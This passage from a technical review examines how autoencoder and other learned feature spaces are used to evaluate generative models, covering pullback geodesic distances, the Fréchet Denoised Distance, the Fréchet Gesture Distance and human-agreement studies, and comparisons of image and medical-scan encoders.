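This makes a dropped mode look less serious. If a generator perfectly reproduces the group near 0 but produces nothing else, Chamfer-Coverage (the average distance from a real sample to the nearest generated one) is about 50 on the data. On the codes it is about 0.4, because the missing group begins at the border. A real sample just across the border may even count as covered.

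### Measuring distance through the decoder

The decoder's abrupt switch shows that the two groups are far apart, so one remedy is to include the decoder in the measurement. Take a path γ(t) through the latent space that starts at z₁ when t = 0 and ends at z₂ when t = 1. Decode every point on it, which gives a path in data space, and measure the length of that path. The pullback distance is the smallest length that any path between the two codes can have:

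d(z₁, z₂) = min over γ of ∫₀¹ ‖J(γ(t)) γ′(t)‖ dt

Here γ′(t) is the direction and speed of travel through the latent space. J is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the output changes with each number in the code. In practice, a program decodes a series of points along the path, adds up the distances between successive outputs, and adjusts the path until the total stops falling. The shortest path is called a geodesic.

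*Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry* (Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a sphere and a flat map of it. Two places at 60° north on opposite sides of the Earth lie on a horizontal line on a map of latitude and longitude. Following that line covers about 10,000 km, while the route over the North Pole is about 6,700 km. Another map projection would change the straight line but not the length of the polar route. Similarly, warping the latent space changes the codes along a path, but the decoder, altered to match, turns them into the same samples, so the pullback distance stays the same.

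In the example with values near 0 and 100, any path from −0.01 to 0.01 must cross the border, so the pullback distance between these codes is about 100, which again shows the gap in the data.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 15,000 small images of a pendulum at different angles, each encoded as two numbers. The codes formed a ring. Over 100 pairs of images, the straight line between two codes had an average decoded length of 0.820, compared with 0.319 for the geodesic. The geodesic's length was proportional to the angle between the two pendulums. In one MNIST example, the straight line between two codes passed through four kinds of digit and had a length of 74.3, while the geodesic passed through two and had a length of 62.9.

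The pendulum result depended on heavy smoothing of the decoder's geometry. With little smoothing, the straight line across the empty middle of the ring was shorter than the path around it. More generally, Hauberg explains that a decoder may produce almost the same output throughout a region with no training data, so crossing it adds almost nothing to a path's length. He calls these regions "teleports". When he fitted a standard smooth regression to data on a circle, the shortest paths avoided the data and went through the empty regions.

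The usual correction makes paths longer where the decoder is uncertain. For a decoder that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, Arvanitidis and colleagues give a version that counts changes in both. This lengthens shortcuts through empty regions, but only if the standard deviation rises steeply away from the data.

### Thirty retrained models

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that pullback distances are identifiable and then tested how stable they are in practice. The theorem concerns two models with smooth decoders that produce exactly the same distribution of data, and it makes four assumptions:

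- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This is a technical condition that any computer's range of numbers satisfies.
- The decoder is injective.
- The decoder's Jacobian has full rank everywhere, so a small step in any direction changes the output.
- All decoders in the model family can produce the same set of outputs.

Together, these assumptions make the decoder's outputs a smooth surface in data space that doesn't cross itself. The two models' latent spaces are then maps of the same surface. To get from one latent space to the other, we decode a code with the first model and find the code that the second model decodes to the same output. This conversion preserves the length of every path, as measured on the surface, so the pullback distance between two samples is the same in both models. Angles and volumes measured on the surface are identifiable for the same reason.

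A further proposition is that ordinary straight-line distances are identifiable only if the surface is flat, meaning it has zero curvature, like a sheet of paper that may be rolled up but not stretched. Real data may not lie on such a surface, but one can train an autoencoder to make its surface flatter. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) does this for measurements of individual cells, then checks how well straight-line and pullback distances agree, including whether they give each cell the same neighbours.

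Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting weights, giving each model eight decoders instead of one to account for uncertainty. In each model, they measured the distances between the same 100 randomly chosen pairs of test images. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. A low value means that retraining hardly changes the distance.

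They did this on two datasets. The first contained images of three of the ten MNIST digits, each encoded as two numbers, and used a decoder that is guaranteed to be injective. The second was CelebA, a collection of face photographs, each encoded as 64 numbers. It used an ordinary decoder that may not be injective, although they checked that its Jacobian had full rank. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did, and the amount of variation was more consistent from pair to pair.

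The published significance test is easy to misread because it reverses the usual null hypothesis. The paper states its null hypothesis as "geodesic distances vary less than the Euclidean", and reports t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA, with p = 1.00 for both. These p-values mean that the test found no evidence against geodesic distances varying less, which is not in itself evidence that they do. The conventional test would start from the opposite hypothesis, and the same t-statistics would then give p-values very close to 0. Those p-values would somewhat overstate the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models, but the direction of the result is clear.

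The CelebA result is encouraging because it suggests that pullback distances are more stable even when the theorem may not apply. But the experiment compared them with plain distances between codes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement whitening alone could have achieved. It also tested only whether distances between pairs of images become more stable, not whether rankings of generators do.

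### What the pullback distance costs

The computer has to find a new path for every pair of codes. Comparing 10,000 real samples with 10,000 generated ones involves 100 million pairs, which would take almost four months on one processor at a tenth of a second per pair. A program could save time by calculating paths only between codes that are already fairly close, but it might miss neighbours that the warp has pushed apart.

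Some approximations of the exact distance need less computation. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) avoids computing the Jacobian by learning a prior that follows the density of the real codes and making distances longer where that density is low. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) also uses a simplified version, and notes that pullback methods need calibration for the model being used. Such approximations do not necessarily keep the guarantee that the exact distance has.

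The Fréchet distance also needs replacing, because its formula assumes a flat space in which codes have an ordinary average. On a curved surface, the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data can serve as the average, but there may be more than one such point. Scores that use only distances between pairs of codes, such as the coverage score and Chamfer distance, are easier to adapt.

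Many autoencoders also violate the assumption that the decoder is injective. If two codes decode to the same image, the path between them can still have a positive length because it may pass through other images. Two nearly identical samples could therefore get codes in different parts of the space and appear far apart.

Finally, the result depends on how distance is measured in data space. When *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) changed the data-space distance to favour images of blond people, the shortest path between two faces went through blond faces. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) reports that geodesic distances give consistent results across separately trained networks, but that their properties depend on the chosen output space and the distance used there.

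For images, pullback distance is based on pixel distance by default, which brings back the problem that latent codes were supposed to solve. A path between two points can't be shorter than the straight line between them, so the pullback distance is at least the pixel distance between the two decoded images. The striped picture and its shifted copy look the same but are far apart in pixels, so if the decoder can reproduce both, they are also far apart in pullback distance. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) makes a similar criticism, and adds that using a standard classifier's features instead brings in its sensitivity to tiny changes that people can't see.

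Syrota and colleagues respond that most data have units of measurement, which makes it easier to choose a distance, and that stating the choice openly makes an analysis more transparent. The first point is convincing for joint positions measured in centimetres, but less so for photographs. For photographs, the pullback distance removes the arbitrariness introduced by training, but researchers still have to choose what counts as similar.

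### Does a frozen encoder avoid the problem?

The evaluation uses one frozen encoder, so any distortion of distances in its latent space applies equally to every generator. Anyone with the same weights and samples will get the same ranking. One can also track a single generator during training, because the scale stays the same.

Some rankings also depend little on the choice of encoder. If generator A had a standard deviation of 0.5 on both axes and generator B had 0.6 on both, B would have the smaller Fréchet distance however we stretched the axes. In the original example, though, A and B had different faults, and the ranking depended on how heavily the latent space weighted each one. This is probably common when measuring coverage, since two generators may drop different modes. The frozen encoder weights those modes consistently, but the weights may be an accident of training, and retraining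 it with another random seed could reverse the ranking.

Freezing the encoder doesn't make a small distance more trustworthy either. If the encoder compresses the region where a generator fails, it will do so in every evaluation, and new samples will get the same misleadingly good score. Publishing the weights lets other researchers reproduce that score, but they would need a differently trained encoder to find out whether the score depends on the compression.

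## Autoencoder metrics tested on images and human motion

How much these problems matter depends on the data and the autoencoder, so each metric needs testing. Researchers have mostly either damaged real samples and checked that the distance rises, or asked people to judge the output of several generators and checked whether the metric matches their judgments. Most of these tests use images and human gestures, and very few involve a generator that omits part of the real data.

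### Faces and bicycles

Buzuti and Thomaz (2023), in *Fréchet AutoEncoder Distance*, kept FID's formula but took the means and covariances from a vector-quantised autoencoder instead of Inception-v3. They argue that the autoencoder's feature space groups images from a particular domain more intuitively and in a more visually plausible way than Inception's. Fan, Trigui and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Plausibility Evaluation for Generated Designs with Denoising Autoencoder*, say that the metric follows increasing damage to pictures of human and animal faces more consistently than FID. They found that it penalised visual flaws such as noise more heavily than structural errors of comparable strength.

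For engineering designs, Fan and colleagues wanted a metric that penalises missing parts more than noise, because a designer can recognise a bicycle through some noise but has no use for one with a part missing. Their metric, the Fréchet Denoised Distance (FDD), therefore uses a denoising autoencoder.

The encoder has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and each halves the width and height, so an image of 299 by 299 pixels shrinks to a grid of 10 by 10. The final code has 2,048 numbers. Inception-v3 has the same input size and code length. Fan and colleagues trained the network on 45,000 ImageNet photographs. They scaled the pixels to lie between −1 and 1, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and penalised the squared difference between the network's output and the clean photograph. They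 also trained a smaller version on BIKED, a collection of bicycle designs. It takes greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels and has a code of 64 numbers.

The sensitivity test used 300 bicycle images and 100 each of chairs, faces and ImageNet photographs. Each group had five damaged copies: two with different kinds of noise, one with patches blanked out, one with patches swapped, and one with both swapped patches and noise. FID and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features were higher, meaning worse, for the noisy images than for those with blanked or swapped patches. FDD was higher for the images with blanked or swapped patches, which a designer would also rank as worse.

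This result is weaker than it looks because Fan and colleagues chose the amount of each kind of damage so that the structural errors would look worse than the noise. A different choice could have changed the order. FDD's tolerance of Gaussian noise is also unsurprising, since its encoder was trained to remove it. In a second test, Fan and colleagues damaged 1,000 bicycles and 1,000 chairs by increasing amounts, and FDD rose consistently as each kind of damage increased.

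The third test compared FDD with human judgement. Fan and colleagues trained five generators on the bicycle images, produced 5,000 bicycles with each, and sorted the designs by hand into plausible and implausible. They used each generator's share of implausible designs as the true ranking. EDM, a diffusion model, had the best FID, 7.84, although many of its bicycles were implausible. Two other diffusion models, DDPM and DDIM, produced much more plausible bicycles but had worse FIDs of 11.77 and 31.35. FDD agreed far better with the human ranking.

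The metrics in this comparison used 1,000 images per generator, too few for a full-rank covariance matrix of 2,048 features. The version with 64 features avoids this problem and ranked the five generators in the same order, so the small sample doesn't seem to have affected the ranking, at least for these models.

None of the three tests measured coverage. In the first two, every original image had a damaged copy in the other set, so no kind of bicycle or chair was missing. The human error rate in the third ignored variety, so a generator that drew the same perfect bicycle 5,000 times would have had an error rate of zero. If the five generators differed in variety, a metric that responded to the difference could have agreed less well with the human ranking.

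### The Fréchet Gesture Distance

The tests on human motion come a little closer to measuring coverage. In *Speech Gesture Generation from the Trimodal Context*, Yoon, Cha and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Gesture Distance (FGD) to evaluate a model that generates upper-body gestures to go with speech. Each sample is 34 frames, or a little over two seconds, and each frame consists of nine unit vectors for the directions of the neck, head, shoulders and arms.

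They trained the autoencoder on about 175 minutes of Human3.6M, motion-capture data of seven actors performing 17 scenarios, such as having a discussion or buying something. The gestures they wanted to evaluate came from 97 hours of TED talks. The encoder had therefore learned from a small amount of motion recorded in quite different situations.

The researchers first added noise to real TED gestures and compared FGD with a simpler measure, the average error in joint positions. Both rose as the noise increased. One kind of noise moved every joint slightly, which distorted the poses but left them recognisably human. The other moved a few joints a long way, so the neck could end up outside the body. On average, FGD was higher for the second kind but the joint error was not, and the researchers thought FGD's ranking better matched how the poses looked.

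Another test changed the variety of the gestures by multiplying each pose's deviation from the average pose by a constant. A factor of 2 exaggerates every gesture, and a factor of 0 turns them all into the same motionless pose. The joint error was about the same in both cases, because each joint ends up equally far from its true position. FGD was much larger for the motionless pose, so it responds when a generator loses all its variety.

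If the codes depended linearly on the poses, factors of 0 and 2 would change every standard deviation by the same amount, and the Fréchet formula would give the same distance for both. The difference must come from a nonlinear step, such as the encoder or the conversion of each limb to a unit vector, and another encoder might not produce it. The test also removed all variety at once, so it doesn't show whether FGD would rise if a generator lost only its pointing gestures.

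FGD did badly on temporal noise, which consists of sudden jerks, because the autoencoder smoothed them away. The joint error also missed them because it treats each frame separately. When people compared clips with temporal noise, FGD matched their judgments only 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

A very different network had the same weakness. Maiorca, Yoon and Dutoit (2022), in *Evaluating the Quality of a Synthesized Motion with the Fréchet Motion Distance*, turned whole-body motion into small colour pictures, with one column per frame, one row per limb, and the three spatial coordinates as red, green and blue. They took a version of ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it to reconstruct these pictures for six Human3.6M actors, and tested it on a seventh. The distance rose with every kind of noise, for sequences of 18, 34 and 64 frames, but much less with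 temporal noise than with the others. This suggests the weakness comes from training by reconstruction rather than from one particular network.

### Agreement with people

Yoon and colleagues then asked people to choose between pairs of clips. In the first session, the clips showed real gestures and 14 damaged versions of them. In the second, they showed real gestures and the output of ten trained generators. Each person answered only one of three questions: which motion they preferred, which looked more human, or which fitted the speech better. The table shows how often each metric matched a person's choice, and how often people agreed with one another.

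| | FGD | Joint error | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged gestures: preference | 64.8% | 50.9% | 83.3% |
| Damaged gestures: human-likeness | 63.6% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| Damaged gestures: fit with speech | 66.3% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Generators: preference | 70.5% | 37.7% | 73.1% |
| Generators: human-likeness | 59.6% | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Generators: fit with speech | 70.2% | 32.8% | 94.4% |

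FGD beat the joint error on every question. The joint error did worse than chance on the generators, probably because standing still keeps it low. One model's joint error was lowest after six passes through the training data, when the model produced only static average poses.

FGD scores 70.5% on preference between generators, close to the 73.1% for people, but it is 19 points behind them on human-likeness. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers had tried to choose generators at equal steps of FGD. Models in a real comparison are often much closer together.

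The figures for agreement between people are probably imprecise too. Each person answered 30 questions, drawn at random from 3,150 possible comparisons in the first session and 1,650 in the second. If agreement means that two people judged the same pair of clips on the same question, we would expect only about 7 such cases per question in the first session and 25 in the second. The 83.3% agreement could then mean five cases out of six.

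A large difference in FGD didn't always correspond to a visible difference. The paper's own model had an FGD of 3.7 and an earlier model, Speech2Gesture, had 19.3, but in a separate study with 14 people, the two were hard to tell apart on human-likeness and fit with the speech.

### Reading diversity from the covariance

Yoon and colleagues also tried to find out how much FGD reflects diversity. Their model took the text and audio of the speech and the speaker's identity as input. Its FGD rose from 3.7 to 4.7 without the text, to 4.9 without the audio, and to 6.3 without the speaker's identity. They saw no corresponding drop in motion quality when they removed the speaker's identity, and suspected that the gestures had become less varied.

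They checked their explanation by computing the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the total variance of the codes. It was 299 for human gestures, 258 for the model without text, 250 without audio, and 244 without the speaker's identity. This order fits their explanation.

If two sets of codes have total variances of 299 and 244, the second term of the Fréchet formula is at least (√299 − √244)² ≈ 2.8, so reduced spread accounts for at least that much of the FGD of 6.3. For the model without audio, the same calculation gives at least 2.2 of the 4.9. The minimums differ by only 0.6, while the FGDs differ by 1.4, so the total variances support the explanation but don't establish it.

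Like any measure of spread, the trace also can't show whether particular kinds of gesture are missing. Yoon and colleagues presented the link with diversity as a hypothesis and recommended measuring quality and diversity separately.

### The GENEA Challenge

A larger test followed in the GENEA Challenge 2022, in which ten teams built gesture generators from the same 18 hours of motion capture. In *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people to watch silent clips of full-body motion, and 150 to watch upper-body motion, and rate how human each clip looked from 0 to 100. For FGD, the organisers trained a new autoencoder on the challenge's recordings, so the encoder had at least learned from the right kind of motion.

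They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A perfect distance would have a τ of −1, because more human-looking systems would always have smaller distances. FGD had a τ of −0.49 for full-body motion (p = 0.048) and −0.51 for upper-body motion (p = 0.029). None of the other metrics, including average acceleration and a comparison of movement speeds, correlated significantly with human-likeness.

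FGD ranked 33 of 45 pairs the same way as the viewers for full-body motion, and 41 of 55 for upper-body motion. These counts include the real recordings, which have an FGD of 0 by definition because the metric compares them with themselves. For the generators alone, the published scores give a τ of −0.42 for full-body motion and −0.45 for upper-body motion, neither significant at the 5% level.

A single system can change these figures greatly. Viewers ranked one upper-body generator, labelled USN, fifth of 11, although its FGD was 194 and no other system's exceeded 29. USN is in 6 of the 13 pairs that FGD ordered differently from the viewers. Without USN and the real recordings, τ would be −0.65. All of these values are rough because each group has only about ten systems.

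Kucherenko and colleagues concluded that FGD might be useful for quick checks during development, but that it was unclear how well it could distinguish similar systems and that no metric could replace a study with people. Later papers haven't always repeated these cautions. *Motion-example-controlled Co-speech Gesture Generation Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) cites the challenge when it calls FGD the metric that "most closely aligns with human perception", which may be true, but only because the other metrics did worse.

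The challenge did not measure the diversity of the gestures, so the correlation is evidence only about fidelity. FGD also does not depend on which gesture goes with which speech, so it would stay the same if a generator's gestures were shuffled at random among the recordings. Even a perfect score would not show whether the generator makes the right range of gestures for any particular sentence.

### Which encoder to use

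Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) reviewed 24 recent gesture generators in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* and criticised how their developers had used FGD. Some had used the original encoder, which was trained on Human3.6M, a dataset with a very limited range of gestures. This is a particular problem for measuring coverage, because an encoder trained on few kinds of gesture may not have learned to give different kinds different codes. Other developers had trained their own encoders without checking whether the features matched human perception. Even with the same encoder, scores from different papers were often not comparable because the number of samples differed.

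Encoders trained on gestures are now easier to obtain. *MIBURI* (2026) uses the encoder released with BEAT2 without retraining it. BEAT2 is a dataset with about 60 hours of speech and motion from 25 speakers. *Super Star* (2026) also uses an autoencoder already trained on gestures, and measures diversity separately as the average distance between generated clips.

*DyaDiT* (2026) computes the Fréchet distance directly on joint velocities, without an encoder. A sudden jolt changes these velocities, and there is no autoencoder that can smooth it away. But each joint contributes 900 numbers, three for each of 300 frames, which makes the covariance much harder to estimate than for a short code. The paper also scores real recordings, which gives readers a baseline for the generators.

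The choice of encoder can also change the ranking. In *PersonaGest*, Zhao, Liang and Wang (2026) report FGD under two encoders for seven models, tested on speakers absent from the models' training data. One encoder is part of their own generator, PersonaGest, and the other, VAESKConv, comes from the researchers who released BEAT2. The two columns use different units, so only the order within each column matters.

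| Model | FGD with PersonaGest's encoder | FGD with VAESKConv |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaGest | 2.31 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| PyraMotion | 2.41 (2nd) | 3.76 (3rd) |
| GestureLSM | 2.95 (3rd) | 3.93 (4th) |
| EchoMask | 3.17 (4th) | 5.27 (7th) |
| SemTalk | 3.58 (5th) | 4.30 (6th) |
| EMAGE | 3.67 (6th) | 4.08 (5th) |
| MambaTalk | 3.71 (7th) | 3.75 (2nd) |

PersonaGest ranks first with both encoders, but most of the other six models rank differently. MambaTalk is last with one encoder and second with the other. Of the 15 pairs among those six models, 8 are in opposite orders, which is about what we would expect from two random rankings, so either column is of very little use for choosing among them.

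Zhao and colleagues also asked 21 people to rate the diversity of the motion. They rated SemTalk highest, above the real recordings, though it did worse on the other questions. Zhao and colleagues interpret the high rating as a sign of exaggerated movement rather than a wider range of meaningful gestures. On the computed diversity measure, SemTalk ranked fourth of the seven.

### A distance smaller than that of real motion

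Deichler, Dabral and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation*, report a case in which a low FGD was misleading. They compared two systems that generate pointing gestures in a virtual room. Their own baseline generates the whole motion with a neural network, while RePointer finds a suitable recording of a real person pointing and bends the arm towards the new target. They computed FGD against the recordings in the training set and asked 62 people to rate from 1 to 5 how natural the motion looked.

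| | FGD | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Real motion from a new room | 4.74 | 3.58 |
| Baseline | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| RePointer | 2.36 | 2.95 |

RePointer had half the FGD of real motion, yet people found its motion clearly less natural. Its FGD was very low because it reuses data. Its gestures start from recordings that overlap with the reference set, and it leaves the legs and the other arm unchanged, so its codes stay close to the reference codes. The real motion came from a room that was not in the reference set.

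The ratings show that both systems had room to improve, but by FGD neither did, since even the baseline had a slightly lower FGD than the real motion.

### Looking for missing gestures

In October 2026, Milkin, Liu and colleagues published FGD and the coverage score side by side in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*. They retrained four generators on BEAT2 and tested them on the same 265 sequences. They also report density, which is the average number of real neighbourhoods that contain a generated code, divided by k. A perfect generator would have a density of about 1.

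| Model | FGD | Density | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemConFlow | 2.25 | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| SemTalk | 4.27 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| GestureLSM | 4.27 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| EMAGE | 5.52 | 0.897 | 0.073 |

EMAGE ranks last by FGD but first by coverage. More strikingly, all four models miss more than 90% of the real codes by the coverage measure, including SemConFlow, which has by far the best FGD. With sets of equal size, a perfect generator would score about 0.5 even with k = 1, and more with a larger k.

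EMAGE's density is close to 1, but its coverage is only 0.073. Its codes must therefore be concentrated in a few real neighbourhoods. On average, each of these holds about 12 times as many codes as it would for a perfect generator. Either EMAGE repeats a few typical kinds of motion, or a few unusual recordings have oversized neighbourhoods, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Milkin and colleagues also asked 49 people to rate the diversity of the motion in silent clips. Of the four generators, SemConFlow was rated highest, followed by SemTalk and EMAGE, which were close, and then GestureLSM. FGD also ranked SemConFlow best, but it could not separate GestureLSM from SemTalk. The coverage score ranked GestureLSM worst, as the raters did. Four models are too few to justify preferring either metric.

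The ratings don't measure coverage either. Each clip lasted ten seconds. A viewer can judge whether the movement in a clip is varied, but not whether the generator ever produces a shrug, counting on the fingers or pointing backwards. To notice that a kind of gesture is missing, a viewer would have to check a large part of the output against a list of expected gestures.

Another of their measures, Semantic Gesture Preservation, similarly looks at moments when the real speaker made a meaningful gesture, such as pointing at something or tracing its shape. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can analyse video, classifies what the generated figure does at the same moment. The score falls when the figure makes only a beat, a rhythmic movement that carries no meaning of its own. In 15 clips with 80 such moments, beats replaced the meaningful gestures about 56% of the time for EMAGE, 58% for SemConFlow,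 60% for SemTalk and 74% for GestureLSM.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that generators lose particular kinds of gesture, and it needs no latent space. However, only beats lower the score, so a figure that stood completely still would count as preserving every gesture.

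## How autoencoder features compare with other learned features

Researchers who evaluate gestures have often trained an autoencoder because nothing else was available. Researchers who evaluate images can choose from many networks trained on other tasks. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these networks in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They tried nine encoders, including a masked autoencoder. They computed 17 metrics for 41 image generators and collected 207,000 human judgements to check the results against.

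### What each training task rewards

An image classifier such as Inception-v3 is trained to identify which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belongs to. Its features have to separate those classes, but the training loss does not reward capturing how photographs of the same class differ. ConvNeXt, the other classifier in the comparison, was trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes.

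Some networks learn without labels, by matching different views of an image. SimCLRv2 takes two heavily altered copies of a photograph, for example with different crops or colours, and learns to give them similar codes while keeping the codes of different photographs apart. The code must therefore contain whatever identifies the photograph, but it can leave out anything the alterations change. SwAV groups photographs into clusters and learns to put both copies in the same one. DINOv2 passes the copies through two encoders and learns to predict one output from the other. It also learns to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. Its training set had 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as the standard ImageNet.

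CLIP is trained to predict which caption goes with which image, so its features have to contain the information that captions mention. Captions rarely describe texture or fine detail, which Stein and colleagues suspect is why CLIP's features concentrate on a few main objects.

Reconstruction favours whatever affects many pixels, so a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches, has to record texture and layout across the whole image. data2vec also hides part of the image but predicts features instead of pixels, so it isn't an autoencoder in the usual sense. The ninth encoder, DreamSim, combines three networks trained on views or captions, then further trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

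If a generator of bedroom images gives every room the same wallpaper, an autoencoder's codes would probably show this. A classifier's features might not, and CLIP's might not either if few captions mention wallpaper. If the generator never draws a bedside lamp, the autoencoder's codes are the most likely to miss the omission, because a lamp covers few pixels. CLIP's features might show it, since captions sometimes mention lamps.

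### The classifier's blind spot

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, by Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), examines what FID measures when the images don't fit the ImageNet classes. It also introduces a way to draw heat maps of the parts of an image that affect FID most. Stein and colleagues cite the paper as showing that Inception's features are insensitive to content unrelated to those classes.

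Stein and colleagues applied this method to eight of their encoders. In photographs of faces, the parts with the most influence on FID were usually outside the face, and in photographs of bedrooms they were on a single object. These parts corresponded to the ImageNet class to which Inception assigned the highest probability. A generator could therefore lose much of the variety in its faces without a large rise in FID, as long as the surroundings stayed varied. ConvNeXt's heat maps had similar problems, so using a newer classifier with more classes doesn't solve this problem.

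The DINOv2 heat maps usually covered the structure of the whole image and also highlighted important objects. Those for the masked autoencoder and data2vec spread across textures and shapes, often with less weight on the main object. These patterns are consistent with what the models were trained to do, but they were judged by eye from example images.

### Agreement with people about realism

In the human tests, each participant saw 200 images one at a time, half of them real and half from a single generator, and had to say which were real. At least 25 people took the test for each generator. The measure was the share of images they misjudged, which would be 50% if they could not tell the difference. Four of the 11 ImageNet generators show how far FID was from these judgements:

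| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Images misjudged (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| LDM (diffusion) | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the 11 ImageNet generators, but participants found its images the easiest to identify as fake. By the published figures, FID put only 25 of the 55 pairs of generators in the same order as the participants did, slightly worse than guessing. The guided model accounts for 10 of the 30 disagreements, but without it FID would still agree with the participants on only 25 of 45 pairs.

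Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance agreed far better with human judgments when they computed it on features from CLIP, DINOv2 or the masked autoencoder instead of Inception. Changing the statistic did not help, because with any given encoder, the Fréchet distance, its version corrected for sample size and the kernel distance used in KID all ranked the generators in essentially the same order.

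The masked autoencoder's result is encouraging for reconstruction as a training task, especially since the network learned only from ImageNet. SwAV learned from the same photographs, but its results matched human judgments relatively poorly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, because SwAV was a convolutional network and the masked autoencoder was a large transformer. The result is also little evidence about small autoencoders with a short code, since Stein and colleagues didn't test any. An evaluation autoencoder is normally trained on the kind of image it evaluates, but the masked autoencoder was not when it evaluated faces and bedrooms.

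### What the masked autoencoder treats as variety

Two further tests compared the encoders more directly. In the first, Stein and colleagues checked whether distances between codes agreed with people's judgments of which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. The masked autoencoder and data2vec matched people's judgments best, and SimCLRv2 matched them worst. SimCLRv2's result is unsurprising because it is trained to disregard heavy alterations. Encoders do better on this test if their codes are sensitive to blur, noise and compression, but Stein and colleagues point out that some distortions don't change an image's content and so ideally shouldn't change its code.

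The second test is more relevant to coverage. Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score (an effective number of distinct samples) to measure how varied the real photographs in each ImageNet class were, first with each encoder's features and then with raw pixels. They then compared which classes came out as most varied. The results from the masked autoencoder and data2vec agreed closely with each other and with those from pixels. The results from ConvNeXt, CLIP, SwAV and DINOv2 agreed with those from Inception but much less with those from pixels.

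The two groups of encoders therefore capture different kinds of variety. A class whose photographs have many different backgrounds and lighting conditions may appear varied in a masked autoencoder's features, while a class with many different objects may appear varied in the other group's features. A generator could cover the real data well by one standard and badly by the other, though neither standard is wrong in general.

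Stein and colleagues also mention that a linear classifier trained on a masked autoencoder's features is highly accurate, but labelling each image by its nearest neighbours in the same features is very inaccurate. The code contains the class information, but this information has little effect on ordinary distances between codes. Recall and the coverage score depend on nearest neighbours, so they might count a missing class as covered because images of other classes lie nearby. The good agreement with people was found using the Fréchet distance and may not hold for recall and coverage.

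### Why DINOv2, and whether the case extends to coverage

Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all image metrics. DINOv2's Fréchet distance matched human judgments, and they thought its heat maps best balanced objects and overall structure. It also needed fewer samples. In a test with DiT-XL/2, its distance had about the same relative error with 20,000 images as Inception's had with 50,000. They chose a medium-large version of the network, which encodes 50,000 images in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while the largest version takes 85 minutes.

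However, the human tests measured only realism, so most of this evidence concerns fidelity. This matters for the guided version of DiT-XL/2, because guidance made its images more realistic but less varied within each class. With DINOv2 features, the guided model had a worse Fréchet distance than the unguided one, which is correct if variety counts, but its score was still very strong. Stein and colleagues conclude that the distance emphasises fidelity more than diversity.

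FID ranked the guided model last of the 11, even though people found its images the most realistic. The ranking was wrong about realism but may have been a useful warning about coverage. The high FID could also reflect some other effect of guidance. DINOv2's better agreement with people on single images therefore doesn't make it the better encoder for detecting missing variety.

Recall and the coverage score were not clean measures of diversity either. With the better encoders, both correlated fairly strongly with the human error rate, which Stein and colleagues take as a sign that the two metrics measure more than diversity. That is possible, but the correlation could also arise if the best generators are both more realistic and more diverse.

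Later studies, including Vashist and colleagues' comparison of image generators, have used DINOv2 alongside or instead of Inception, but this doesn't show which encoder measures coverage better.

### Does training on the target domain help?

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested whether an encoder for medical scans should be trained on medical scans. They used 16 generators, four each for chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. The four generators for each kind of image had the same design but used different methods to get more out of limited training data. The researchers computed Fréchet distances with 11 networks, seven trained on ImageNet and four on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

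Five medical specialists looked at real and generated liver scans and mistook 34% of the generated ones for real when the generator used a method called DiffAugment, compared with 10% to 24% for the other three generators. All seven ImageNet networks also ranked DiffAugment first. Three of the four medical networks ranked it last and the other ranked it third, even though their training set, RadImageNet, contains about 300,000 CT scans.

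On the heart scans, DiffAugment images again fooled the specialists most often. All seven ImageNet networks again ranked DiffAugment first, while the medical networks produced different rankings from one another.

The chest X-ray results are less clear than the paper suggests. Three radiologists ranked the four generators, and all seven ImageNet networks gave the same order. The radiologists put a method called ADA second, but every medical network put it last or joint last. In a separate test, five specialists mistook 32% of ADA's images for real, the lowest share of the four generators. That result agrees with the medical networks' ranking of ADA rather than the ImageNet networks'. Each specialist saw only ten generated images per generator, so the percentages are imprecise.

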